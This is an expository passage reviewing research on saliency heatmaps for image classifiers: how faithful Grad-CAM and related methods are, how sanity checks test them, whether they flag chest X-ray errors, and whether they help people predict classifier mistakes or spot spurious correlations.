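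Grad-CAM does better when the evidence for two labels lies in different places. For a photo of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got one map covering the cat and another covering the dog. *When saliency goes off on a tangent* (2021) compared several methods on a few photos, and only Grad-CAM marked separate parts for "hummingbird" and "whistle". Grad-CAM also gave different maps for two dog breeds, but that photo showed two dogs. These results agree with Shen and Huang's finding that heatmaps clearly lowered accuracy for look-alike errors but not for photos with several objects.

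### Answering a different question

Grad-CAM starts from the raw score of one label, before softmax compares the labels, so it doesn't explain why the classifier preferred "Great Pyrenees" to "kuvasz". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) places it among the methods that answer "Why husky?" rather than "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Questions can also differ in breadth. Fur texture may explain why a dog is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it is a dog and not a cat. Elisha and colleagues argue that users may misinterpret the map if the display doesn't specify which question it answers.

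In the worked example, "Great Pyrenees" leads "kuvasz" by 2.7 points, 2.4 because the classifier gives pale fur more weight for that label and 0.3 because it gives dark spots more weight. Even a contrastive heatmap, which maps the difference between two labels, would be brightest on the dog's face here, because the classifier uses the same evidence for both breeds but weights it more heavily for one. To understand the lead, a reader would need to see the channels and their weights, or a description of them.

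### Maps that misrepresent the classifier

Grad-CAM's averaging step can also make a map highlight the wrong places. Suppose the rest of the network in the example did not use the bottom row of the grid. The gradient for pale fur would then be 2.0 in the top two squares and 0 in the bottom two, and Grad-CAM would use the average, 1.0, everywhere. The bottom-left square would get a value of 1.0 × 2 = 2.0 for fur that had no effect on the score. Because the averaging would halve the weight of both channels, the rescaled map would look the same as before.

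*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) reports this kind of error in a trained classifier similar to VGG. The classifier was built so that it could not use the lower part of the image, but the maps still had positive values there. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) gives an example from an ordinary photo, in which the Grad-CAM map suggested that the classifier had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone. HiResCAM, which omits the averaging, showed that other parts of the photo had contributed too. HiResCAM provably reflects the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer.

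How much this matters depends on the classifier. ResNet and DenseNet average each channel over the whole grid before their final layer, so the gradient is the same in every square and Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing. For those networks, switching to HiResCAM would not change the map, so the maps for the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees would look just as similar.

### Scrambling the network's weights

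Because an unfaithful map can look reasonable, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its maps changed. A map that stays the same can't be explaining anything the network learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In another, they trained smaller networks on images with randomly shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from normally trained networks.

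As Adebayo and colleagues scrambled more of the network, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same throughout. The stripes in the tiger cat picture may therefore have come from the photo rather than from anything the network had learned about tiger cats. Guided Backprop maps also look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a basic image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

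Integrated gradients and gradient × input both multiply gradients by pixel values. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps even after much of the network was randomized, because the pixel values still contained the bird. The randomization did mix up the positive and negative values in the maps, but a display that ignores signs would hide that change.

The methods Shen and Huang used did comparatively well in tests of whether heatmaps depend on the classifier. SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, and Fong and colleagues found that extremal perturbation maps changed when they scrambled the classifier's weights. A lack of connection to the classifier is therefore unlikely to explain why Shen and Huang's heatmaps failed to help.

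Later work has weakened the case against Guided Backprop. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that ImageNet photos often show a single centred object. Even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so its map can resemble the correct one even if the method is sound. To avoid this, they paired photos, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backprop passed this test, since its map for the trained network marked only the espresso, while its map for a random network marked both objects.

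Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the test itself. Maps of random noise get excellent scores because they never resemble one another. Scrambling only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method marked as important and measured the change in the classifier's score. By that measure, Guided Backprop did much better than plain gradients.

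Researchers still use the randomisation tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that locate and name objects. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the scrambling test but leaves out a similarity measure because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, which seems right for tasks where the correct map ought to change. A pass shows that a map depends on the network, but the map can still mark the wrong regions.

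Tests that remove or blur regions of an image come closer to measuring faithfulness. However, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that their results depend on how finely researchers divide the image, what they put in place of the removed parts, and whether they track the score of the predicted label or the correct one. The last choice matters for a misclassified photo because the two labels differ. Neither kind of test measures whether more faithful maps help people understand a classifier better.

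### Using heatmaps to detect errors in chest X-rays

Software could use heatmaps to flag probable errors, even where readers see nothing odd, if the heatmaps for right and wrong answers differed consistently. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained two models on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. One was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. The other was a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then tested both models at the NIH, at Stanford Hospital and at a third site made up of two hospitals in Hanoi.

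These models give a separate yes or no for each of up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Each answer about one X-ray counts as a decision, so each model made 303,768 decisions, 262,008 of them at the NIH. Between 47% and 66% of the "yes" answers were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

For each decision, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. They divided the chest's share of the heatmap's total importance by the chest's share of the image area. If the chest takes up half the image and has 80% of the importance, the result is 1.6. They expected higher values for correct "yes" answers than for wrong ones.

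To measure how well a score detects errors, they used the area under the curve (AUC). For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of correct decisions that score above it against the share of wrong decisions that do. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct decisions score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct decision scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

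For detecting errors among DenseNet's "yes" answers, the heatmap measure had an AUC of 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for "yes", was also a weak error detector but did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

The main test was whether heatmaps add anything to confidence. Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector at the NIH from the model's confidence and from how closely its answers for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed. They then compared the detector with and without the heatmap measure at all three sites. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, the measure never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, which would put about 11 more of every 1,000 pairs in the right order.

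In Hanoi, adding the measure of heatmap concentration lowered the AUC of the detector for DenseNet's "yes" answers by 0.023. At the NIH, heatmaps more concentrated on the chest had been linked to slightly more errors among answers of similar confidence, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was linked to correct answers. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from the different mix of findings at the two sites, because the measure was close to useless within single findings at both.

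The limit of 0.011 applies to a detector set up at the training hospital. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers refitted it with labelled X-rays from each site. Refitting raised the AUC for missed findings by up to 0.052, in the vision transformer at Stanford, but still brought no clear gain for wrong "yes" answers. A hospital with enough labelled X-rays might therefore benefit somewhat from heatmaps, though Chapagai and colleagues would rather use those X-rays to adjust the model's thresholds and confidence scores.

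Their explanation for the poor results is that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, just as it does when the finding is real. The maps did depend on the models, since both models passed the scrambling test. For DenseNet, as in the worked example, the map's values (before negative ones are set to zero) add up exactly to the label's raw score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows how the score is spread over the image, which is little help in judging whether the answer is right.

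However, the measure is crude because it treats the whole chest as one region, so a map that marks the healthy lung can score as well as one that marks the diseased spot. A finer measure might detect more errors, but it would require information about where the disease is. Chapagai and colleagues also didn't have anyone read the maps, so the study can't show whether a radiologist would have noticed something their measure missed.

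## Which classifier faults heatmaps help people find

Heatmaps are most useful when a classifier relies on the wrong part of its photos. If the map for every "wolf" covers the snow, a person can spot the fault, because knowing where the relevant features are is then nearly the same as knowing what they are. The best evidence that people do spot such faults comes from Colin and colleagues, who ran the same test on three kinds of photo with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Heatmaps helped a great deal when the classifier relied on the background, somewhat when the photos showed leaves, and not at all when they showed foxes.

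### A test in which people learn from heatmaps

In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, a heatmap for each photo. They then predicted which of two labels the classifier gave to each of seven new photos. Colin and colleagues showed no heatmaps for the new photos, because a heatmap can reveal the answer. If a method simply encoded the label in its heatmap, everyone could score 100% without learning anything about the classifier. Participants could look back at the photos they had studied.

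After screening out uncooperative participants, the researchers had eight groups of about 30 people for each kind of photo. One group saw no heatmaps, and six groups each saw heatmaps from one method. The last group saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of the photo, which software had computed without using the classifier. If those maps had also helped, real heatmaps might have helped only by making people pay more attention.

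The score for each method is a ratio called Utility:

Utility-*K* = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's label for a new photo *x*. The numerator is the probability that a person who has studied *K* photos with heatmaps predicts that label. The denominator is the same probability for a person who has studied them without heatmaps. A ratio above 1 means the heatmaps helped. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so participants get credit for predicting the classifier's mistakes.

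Colin and colleagues combine the ratios after 5, 10 and 15 photos into one score, using the area under the curve. In practice, this score is close to the ratio of average accuracies. People predicted the background-reliant classifier's labels 82.5% of the time on average with Grad-CAM, against 61.6% without heatmaps. The ratio of these accuracies is 1.34, the same as the published score.

The table gives the Utility scores. Bold marks methods that did significantly better than no heatmap. Occlusion, the one method not described so far, covers part of the photo and records how the classifier's score changes.

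| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Eye-catching regions | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

### Snow, leaves and foxes

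For the huskies and wolves, Colin and colleagues trained a classifier on a deliberately biased set of photos so that it relied on the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. It mislabelled half of the photos that participants saw, so someone who named the animal would have matched the classifier only about half the time. After studying five photos, the group shown Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the classifier's labels correctly 78% of the time. The group without heatmaps scored 56% after five photos and 63% after fifteen.

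Heatmaps can help people anticipate at least some mistakes, such as the background errors in Colin and colleagues' study. Shen and Huang found the opposite for background errors, though with few photos. Repetition is one likely reason for the difference. Colin and colleagues' participants saw the same fault repeatedly and could work out a rule, whereas Shen and Huang's had to interpret a different mistake each time.

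The leaves came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to notice details such as the veins or the edge. The Utility scores understate this benefit. People without heatmaps already predicted 75% of the labels, so even perfect accuracy would give a ratio of only 1.33. Plain gradients raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which is 39% of the possible improvement. Grad-CAM achieved 54% of the possible improvement with the huskies. But the leaf test was about how a classifier succeeds at a difficult task, so it provides little evidence about errors.

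Colin and colleagues present their third scenario as a test of whether heatmaps help people understand failures on ImageNet. The photos show only kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50 often confuses. Half of its labels were again wrong. People without heatmaps correctly predicted 60% of the labels. People with the best heatmaps did equally well, and those with Grad-CAM predicted 54%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is strong evidence about one error between look-alike classes, but it can't show that heatmaps are useless for ImageNet errors in general.

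### Why the fox heatmaps didn't help

Colin and colleagues used a pixel-removal test to check whether the heatmaps failed to help on foxes because they were less faithful there. They found no pattern that could explain the failure. In the other two scenarios, some of the most faithful methods by this measure were among the least useful to people.

Another possibility is that the maps were too complicated to read. Colin and colleagues roughly measured complexity by how well each map compresses as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the fox maps were not significantly more complex than the rest.

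The third explanation fit the results better. The researchers used software that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the regions that the maps highlighted for the two classes. The more alike these regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and the regions looked very alike for the foxes. This fits the worked example of the two white dogs, where an accurate map covered the same face for both breeds. However, the correlation comes from three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways, including the classifier and how familiar the objects are. A study of many pairs, ranging from quite different to nearly identical, would test the explanation better.

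*Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis (2024), makes the same distinction, finding heatmaps sufficient for detecting biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel was one of Colin's co-authors, so this is not independent confirmation. The thesis also offers a rival hypothesis, that the problem may be the classifier. If a network distinguishes foxes in a way no person would, even a good explanation may be hard to follow. Fel therefore trained networks to imitate human explanations and found that the networks' accuracy rose.

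### Deciding whether a classifier is fit for sale

Besides predicting what a classifier will do, developers have to decide whether its behaviour is acceptable. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to make this decision. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether each classifier was ready for customers.

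Adebayo and colleagues showed people a classifier that worked normally, one trained on entirely random labels, and one whose last layer had been reset. They also showed the normal classifier being used on breeds it had never seen. People rejected all three faulty set-ups, mainly, they said, because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without heatmaps. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a subject they know nothing about.

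The remaining classifier had learned a spurious correlation, meaning that it used a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but had no real connection with it. Each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and bamboo for the Yorkshire terrier. The test photos had the same backgrounds, so the predicted breeds were presumably mostly right, and the heatmap was the main sign of the fault.

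Most participants noticed that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the photo they expected. The median rating was 2 with plain gradients and SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, so people were doubtful, but some still recommended the classifier. Evidently, people can notice an odd heatmap without concluding that the classifier is unfit for sale, especially when its answers look correct.

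Average ratings depended heavily on the heatmap method. With SmoothGrad, people gave the normal classifier 3.8 and the background-reliant one 2.0. With integrated gradients, the ratings were 2.8 and 3.1, so those heatmaps gave people no useful warning. All participants saw heatmaps, so we can't tell how they would have judged the classifiers without them. The replaced backgrounds may also have looked odd enough to make people suspicious on their own.

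Random labels throughout the training data are an extreme fault. More often, only some labels are wrong, and developers want to find them. Adebayo and colleagues tested this case by computer, flipping 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photos. They then compared two heatmaps of the same training photo, one from a classifier trained with the correct label and one from a classifier trained with the wrong label. For all the methods tested, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. A developer looking through the heatmaps would have had little chance of finding the mislabelled photos.

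### Faults that nobody has suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They showed some participants SmoothGrad heatmaps and others only the predictions. They also warned some participants, but not others, that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal.

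Without heatmaps, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 out of 5, whether or not people had been warned. With SmoothGrad, it was 3 in both cases, but the difference was statistically significant only for people who hadn't been warned. The normal classifier still got a 4 with SmoothGrad, so the heatmaps didn't make people harsher in general. They moved judgements in the right direction, a better result than the paper's title suggests. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, and a faulty classifier with that rating might well go into use.

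Only one group clearly rejected the faulty classifier, giving it a median rating of 2. These participants had received the warning and saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a label depends on a concept the user has named and supplied examples of. TCAV can detect reliance on a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for it. A third kind of explanation, which ranked the training images that had most influenced a prediction, led to the same median rating of 3 for normal and faulty classifiers.

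Adebayo and colleagues also ran computer tests that help explain why heatmaps had such a limited effect. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on dog photos, with a signal added to every image of one class. In one case, every X-ray of a child in the pre-puberty group carried a hospital tag. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time.

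The heatmap marked the tag when an X-ray had one, but a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Heatmaps of untagged X-rays differed somewhat between faulty and normal classifiers, but nothing in them pointed to a tag, and developers seldom have a normal copy of the classifier to compare against. To find the fault, a developer has to pick an image that contains the tag, compute the heatmap for the right class, and recognise the highlighted object as irrelevant.

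Even then, none of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the fault when the added signal was a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the SmoothGrad map and an ideal map marking only the added signal was 0.66 for the tag but 0.20 for the blur.

Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged dog photos to a normal classifier, which did not rely on the tag. Its SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of 0.73 to the ideal map of the fault, close to the 0.76 for the classifier that did rely on the tag. A developer who expects a problem with tags could easily reject a sound classifier on this evidence. Müller describes an experiment in which heatmaps helped participants recognise that a classifier relied on an unwanted feature, but were less help in recognising that it did not.

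### How far the pattern generalises

In Müller's review, null results were more common than benefits, which were more common than harm, but some studies fall into more than one group. Colin and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves, for example, counts as a benefit because methods such as Grad-CAM helped participants, and as a null result because three of the six methods brought no significant improvement.

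For the same reason, the counts aren't effect sizes. They show how many studies found an outcome at least once, not how large it was or how many people took part. A study in which heatmaps helped overall but did harm in one condition counts once toward each total. Studies with more conditions also have more chances to appear in every category. Müller included studies regardless of their quality, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of human performance.

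Sorting the studies by what people had to work out, as Müller does, is more informative. Heatmaps helped most consistently with finding bugs and biases. They consistently failed to help people understand why a classifier confused particular images, as with the foxes and in Shen and Huang's experiments. Müller's explanation is that a heatmap shows only locations, so it helps when the task requires a location.

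This account fits most of the results, but not all. In one study in the review, some classifiers had learned from the photos and others from captions printed on them, and people could not always tell which from the heatmaps. A caption has a definite location, so heatmaps ought to reveal this fault. The difficulty may arise partly because, as with the tags, a heatmap can mark a caption that the classifier doesn't use.

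The evidence that heatmaps help people find biases is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Müller cites eight publications for it, but two of them report how developers work with heatmaps and what they think of them, and Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study had no group without heatmaps. In both the husky experiment and Adebayo and colleagues' studies, the researchers planted a strong bias. A bias that affected one photo in fifty would appear on far fewer maps, and people who looked at fifteen photos would usually miss it.

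### What developers say about heatmaps

In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five developers whose work included detecting fake receipts and sorting images into over 4,000 classes. All five used heatmaps to look for weaknesses in their networks. One called heatmaps "clearly the path towards understanding how to improve the model" and went back to the data to find the cause when a network made an unreasonable mistake. Another used them to compare networks. A third cared more about whether a network used the right part of the image than about its test accuracy, because no test set covers every case that will come up in use.

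The developers also found the work exhausting. They had to go through heatmaps one at a time and decide by rule of thumb whether each looked reasonable. After finding a few suspicious maps, a developer may still not know whether the problem affects the whole dataset or what to do about it.

A few heatmaps give only a rough idea of how common a fault is. If a developer checks ten randomly chosen mistakes and three of the heatmaps highlight the background, the share of all mistakes with such a heatmap could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). Developers who choose striking examples instead of random ones learn even less about that share.

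Müller reports a 2022 study by Balayn and colleagues in which AI experts sometimes settled on an apparent problem after a few examples and didn't look for others. Participants also tended to treat the features highlighted in correctly labelled photos as relevant and those in misclassified photos as irrelevant. This habit can hide the fault in a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, because most of its labels may be right and people would then treat the highlighted snow as relevant. Yet heatmaps also helped some developers in the study see that a classifier could have a bug even when its answers were correct.

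Sun and colleagues tried to make the search more systematic with a tool called DeepFuse. It collects the validation images in which the heatmap overlaps with surrounding objects, such as a snowboard in a photo that the classifier has to label "man" or "woman". It then suggests a more reasonable region for each image, which the developer can confirm or correct, and retrains the classifier to use those regions. Twelve experienced developers tried it on a gender classifier over two days. All of them produced a more accurate classifier than existing techniques did, and its heatmaps were more often in the right place. Collecting all the suspicious maps also gives developers a better idea of how common a fault is. But the tool still needs someone who can tell which region is wrong, so it would be little help with the two foxes, where the classifier may already be using the right part of the animal.

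## What people assume about the classifier when they read an explanation

People tend to fill in what a heatmap leaves unexplained by starting from what they see in the photo. Researchers call this belief projection, the assumption that the classifier will interpret an image as the person does. Someone who clearly sees a barn expects the label "barn", which makes errors hard to anticipate.

### Predicting one of two labels

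*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations make people less likely to assume that a classifier shares their beliefs. The researchers told 631 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that a robot classified images and sometimes made mistakes. The workers saw 150 photos and predicted which of two labels the robot would give each one, but never found out whether their predictions were right.

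The robot was a ResNet-50 classifier with a modified final layer. It had mislabelled 100 of the photos. For example, it had labelled a photo of a barn with a weathervane "flagpole". For these photos, the two options were the correct label and the classifier's wrong one. For the other 50 photos, the options were the correct label and one that the classifier often confused with it.

The 76 people who saw no explanations predicted 85.3% of the classifier's right answers but only 32.5% of its errors. Tossing a coin would give about 50% on both kinds of photo, so they did worse than chance on the errors. A person who recognises every object and expects the classifier to agree would predict all 50 right answers and none of the 100 errors, which is 33% overall.

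### Bayesian teaching

Yang and colleagues chose their explanations with a method called Bayesian teaching. It treats an explanation as a lesson and prefers the lesson most likely to lead a learner to the intended conclusion, which here is the classifier's label, right or wrong. In symbols,

*P*(*E* | *y*, *x*) ∝ *L*(*y* | *x*, *E*)

where *x* is the photo, *y* is the classifier's label and *E* is a set of example images. *L* is the probability that a simulated learner who has seen only those examples would give the photo the label *y*. The formula makes the chance of choosing a set of examples proportional to that probability.

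Each set had four training images, two from the class the classifier had chosen (*E*₁) and two from the other option (*E*₂). The simulated learner compares how well the photo fits each pair:

*L*(*y* | *x*, *E*) = *q*(*x* | *E*₁) / (*q*(*x* | *E*₁) + *q*(*x* | *E*₂))

Here *q* measures how probable the photo is as another member of the pair's class. If the barn photo scores 0.09 with two flagpole pictures and 0.01 with two barn pictures, *L* is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9. For each photo, the software drew 1,000 random pairs from each class, giving a million possible sets. One group of participants saw "helpful" sets, for which *L* was above 0.8. Another saw sets with *L* spread evenly from 0 to 1, some of which pointed towards the wrong prediction.

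The heatmaps follow the same logic, with parts of the photo in place of example images. The software made 1,000 random masks, each of which hid some parts of the photo, and recorded the classifier's score for the label under each mask. The heatmap is the average of the masks, weighted by those scores:

*H* = Σ *m*ᵢ *g*(*y* | *x*, *m*ᵢ) / Σ *g*(*y* | *x*, *m*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is a mask and *g* is the score. With just two masks, one showing only the left half of the photo and scoring 0.9 and the other showing only the right half and scoring 0.1, the left half would get an importance of 0.9 and the right half 0.1. This is essentially an existing heatmap method called RISE. Unlike the examples, the heatmaps went through no test of helpfulness, and each photo simply got the map that the formula produced.

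Yang and colleagues computed the heatmaps on the ordinary ResNet-50, but participants had to predict the labels of the modified version. When the two networks disagreed, the heatmap showed the parts of the image that counted as evidence in the ordinary network for a label that only the modified one had chosen.

### A gain on errors and a loss on right answers

The main comparison was between the 76 people who saw no explanations and 66 who saw both helpful examples and heatmaps.

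| | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong (100 photos) | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Classifier right (50 photos) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| All 150 photos | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall improvement depends on the unusual share of errors. People gained 11.4 percentage points on errors and lost 6.4 on right answers. If a classifier is wrong on a share *e* of photos, explanations improve overall prediction only when

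*e* × 11.4 > (1 − *e*) × 6.4

which works out at *e* above about 36%. This assumes that both rates would stay the same for a different classifier and a different mix of photos. They might not, because Yang and colleagues took half of their classes from the ones the classifier found easiest or hardest, and the rest from those it most often confused with them.

Under that assumption, explanations would lower the share of labels people predict by about 2.6 points for a classifier that is wrong 21% of the time, like the one in the 2020 guessing experiment. People would predict 74% of its labels without explanations and 72% with them. Someone who always expected the correct label would predict 79%. But missing an error often does more harm than wrongly suspecting one. For that classifier, explanations would still be worth having if predicting an error were more than about twice as important as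 predicting a correct label.

### Better judgement or more doubt

The explanations made people more likely to expect an error, whether or not there was one. Without explanations, people expected the classifier to choose the correct label for 85.3% of the photos it got right and 67.5% of those it got wrong. With explanations, these figures fell to 78.9% and 56.0%. The gap grew from 17.8 to 22.9 points, which suggests that people also became slightly better at telling the classifier's errors from its correct answers.

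Psychologists separate these effects with an index called d′. They convert each percentage into a position on the normal curve and take the difference, which is 0 for anyone who can't tell the two kinds of photo apart, however suspicious that person is. Without explanations, d′ calculated from the group averages is 1.05 − 0.45 = 0.60. With them, it is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. By this measure, the explanations did little to help people tell errors from right answers. But individual scores varied more with explanations than without, so some people may have learned a good deal.

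In comparisons across all 15 versions of the task, heatmaps multiplied the odds of predicting an error by about 1.5 and the odds of predicting a right answer by about 0.6. Helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of predicting a right answer, compared with the mixed sets, but made no clear difference to the odds of predicting an error.

One likely reason is that the simulated learner was itself a ResNet-50. When the classifier is right, its label matches what a person sees in the photo, so examples that lead the network to that label can also lead the person to it. When the classifier is wrong, the examples have to lead a person to a conclusion that looks false, and a learner built on the same network is poor at predicting which examples will do that. The learner's predictions tracked people's success on the classifier's right answers but not on its errors.

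### Projection or trust in AI

People may also predict few errors because they believe that AI is nearly always right. Yang and colleagues cite the effect of familiarity as part of their evidence for belief projection. Seven raters judged whether they could match the photos in each pair of classes to the right labels. When the classes were familiar, participants predicted more of the classifier's right answers and fewer of its errors. This fits belief projection, but people who blindly trust AI would produce the same pattern, because they would still need to recognise the object to know which label was correct.

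Other studies support both accounts. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted that the classifier would be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right only 42.9% of the time. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated AI systems relative to themselves, which looks more like trust. They also expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence against this. People with this expectation who see a classifier name cars correctly may expect it to be just as good with birds.

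*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) offers better evidence for projection. People predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Believing that AI is accurate explains this less easily, since the predictions were compared with other people's choices, not a right answer. Research on object detectors, which find and name things in a scene, also points to projection. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier studies that found people underestimate a detector's reliability after it fails on an image that looks easy to them.

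Both assumptions probably play a part, and they would need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the classifier is could correct excessive trust, but it would not show them which photos the classifier is likely to misclassify.

### Comparing a heatmap with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a formula for how people read heatmaps. They propose that a person imagines which region they would mark themselves to justify each label, then favours the label whose imagined map looks more like the real one. The formula is Bayes' rule:

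*P*(label | heatmap, photo) ∝ *p*(heatmap | label, photo) × *P*(label | photo)

The last term is what the person expected before seeing the heatmap. The middle term is λ exp(−λ(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the heatmap and the person's own map for that label. The constant λ determines how strongly a mismatch counts, and the researchers fitted it to the data.

One photo in the study had the options "toaster", the correct label, and "quill", the classifier's answer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person first gives "toaster" a 70% chance. They then see a heatmap whose similarity is 0.3 to the region they would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the region they would mark for a quill. With λ set to 4, the evidence for "toaster" relative to "quill" is exp(−2.8)/exp(−0.8), or about 0.14. The person's estimate for "toaster" falls to 0.7 × 0.14 / (0.7 ×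 0.14 + 0.3), about 24%. Participants in the study did change their minds in this direction.

For look-alikes such as the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, a person would mark the same region for both labels. The two likelihoods then cancel, so the explanation doesn't change what the person expects.

To test the theory, the researchers had one set of participants outline the important regions in 89 photos, 65 people for the correct labels and 72 for the alternatives. Other participants predicted the classifier's labels, 41 without heatmaps and 46 with them. The classifier had mislabelled 59 of the photos, about two thirds, yet people without heatmaps expected the correct label 73% of the time. Heatmaps made people's predictions more accurate by about 14 percentage points on the photos the classifier had mislabelled, and slightly less accurate on those it had labelled correctly. This experiment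 used no example images, which confirms that heatmaps alone can produce the gain on errors.

The heatmap's effect varied a lot between photos, and for 33 of the 89, people predicted the classifier's label less well with the heatmap than without it. The theory's predictions for each photo had a correlation of 0.86 with people's answers, but the formula includes the expectations measured in the group without heatmaps, and those alone would predict many of the answers. In a stricter test, the full formula was significantly more accurate than one that used only those expectations, so people's own imagined maps do seem to matter.

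However, the formula doesn't account for a heatmap that looks wrong for every label. If a map of the barn photo marked only the sky, it would resemble neither the barn region nor the flagpole region, so under the formula the person's expectation would hardly change. But people might well take such a map as a sign that something had gone wrong. According to the 2021 study, heatmaps may have helped with errors partly by exposing parts of the photo that fit neither class.

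### Why the guessing experiment found a loss

Shen and Huang found that heatmaps made people worse at identifying wrong labels, but in both of these experiments heatmaps made people better at predicting errors. Much of the difference comes from the answer options. In the two-option task, the only alternative to the correct label is the classifier's wrong one, so a person who suspects a mistake, for whatever reason, can pick that label without working out what the mistake was.

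Shen and Huang's participants already knew that the classifier was wrong and only had to pick its answer from five options, so a heatmap that made them more suspicious would not have helped. The results are compatible if heatmaps make people more willing to believe that the classifier has made an error but don't help them work out which error it made.

The fox experiment by Colin and colleagues, in which heatmaps didn't help, fits this account. It also had two options, but participants had already seen many of the classifier's mistakes and had little reason to assume it was always right.

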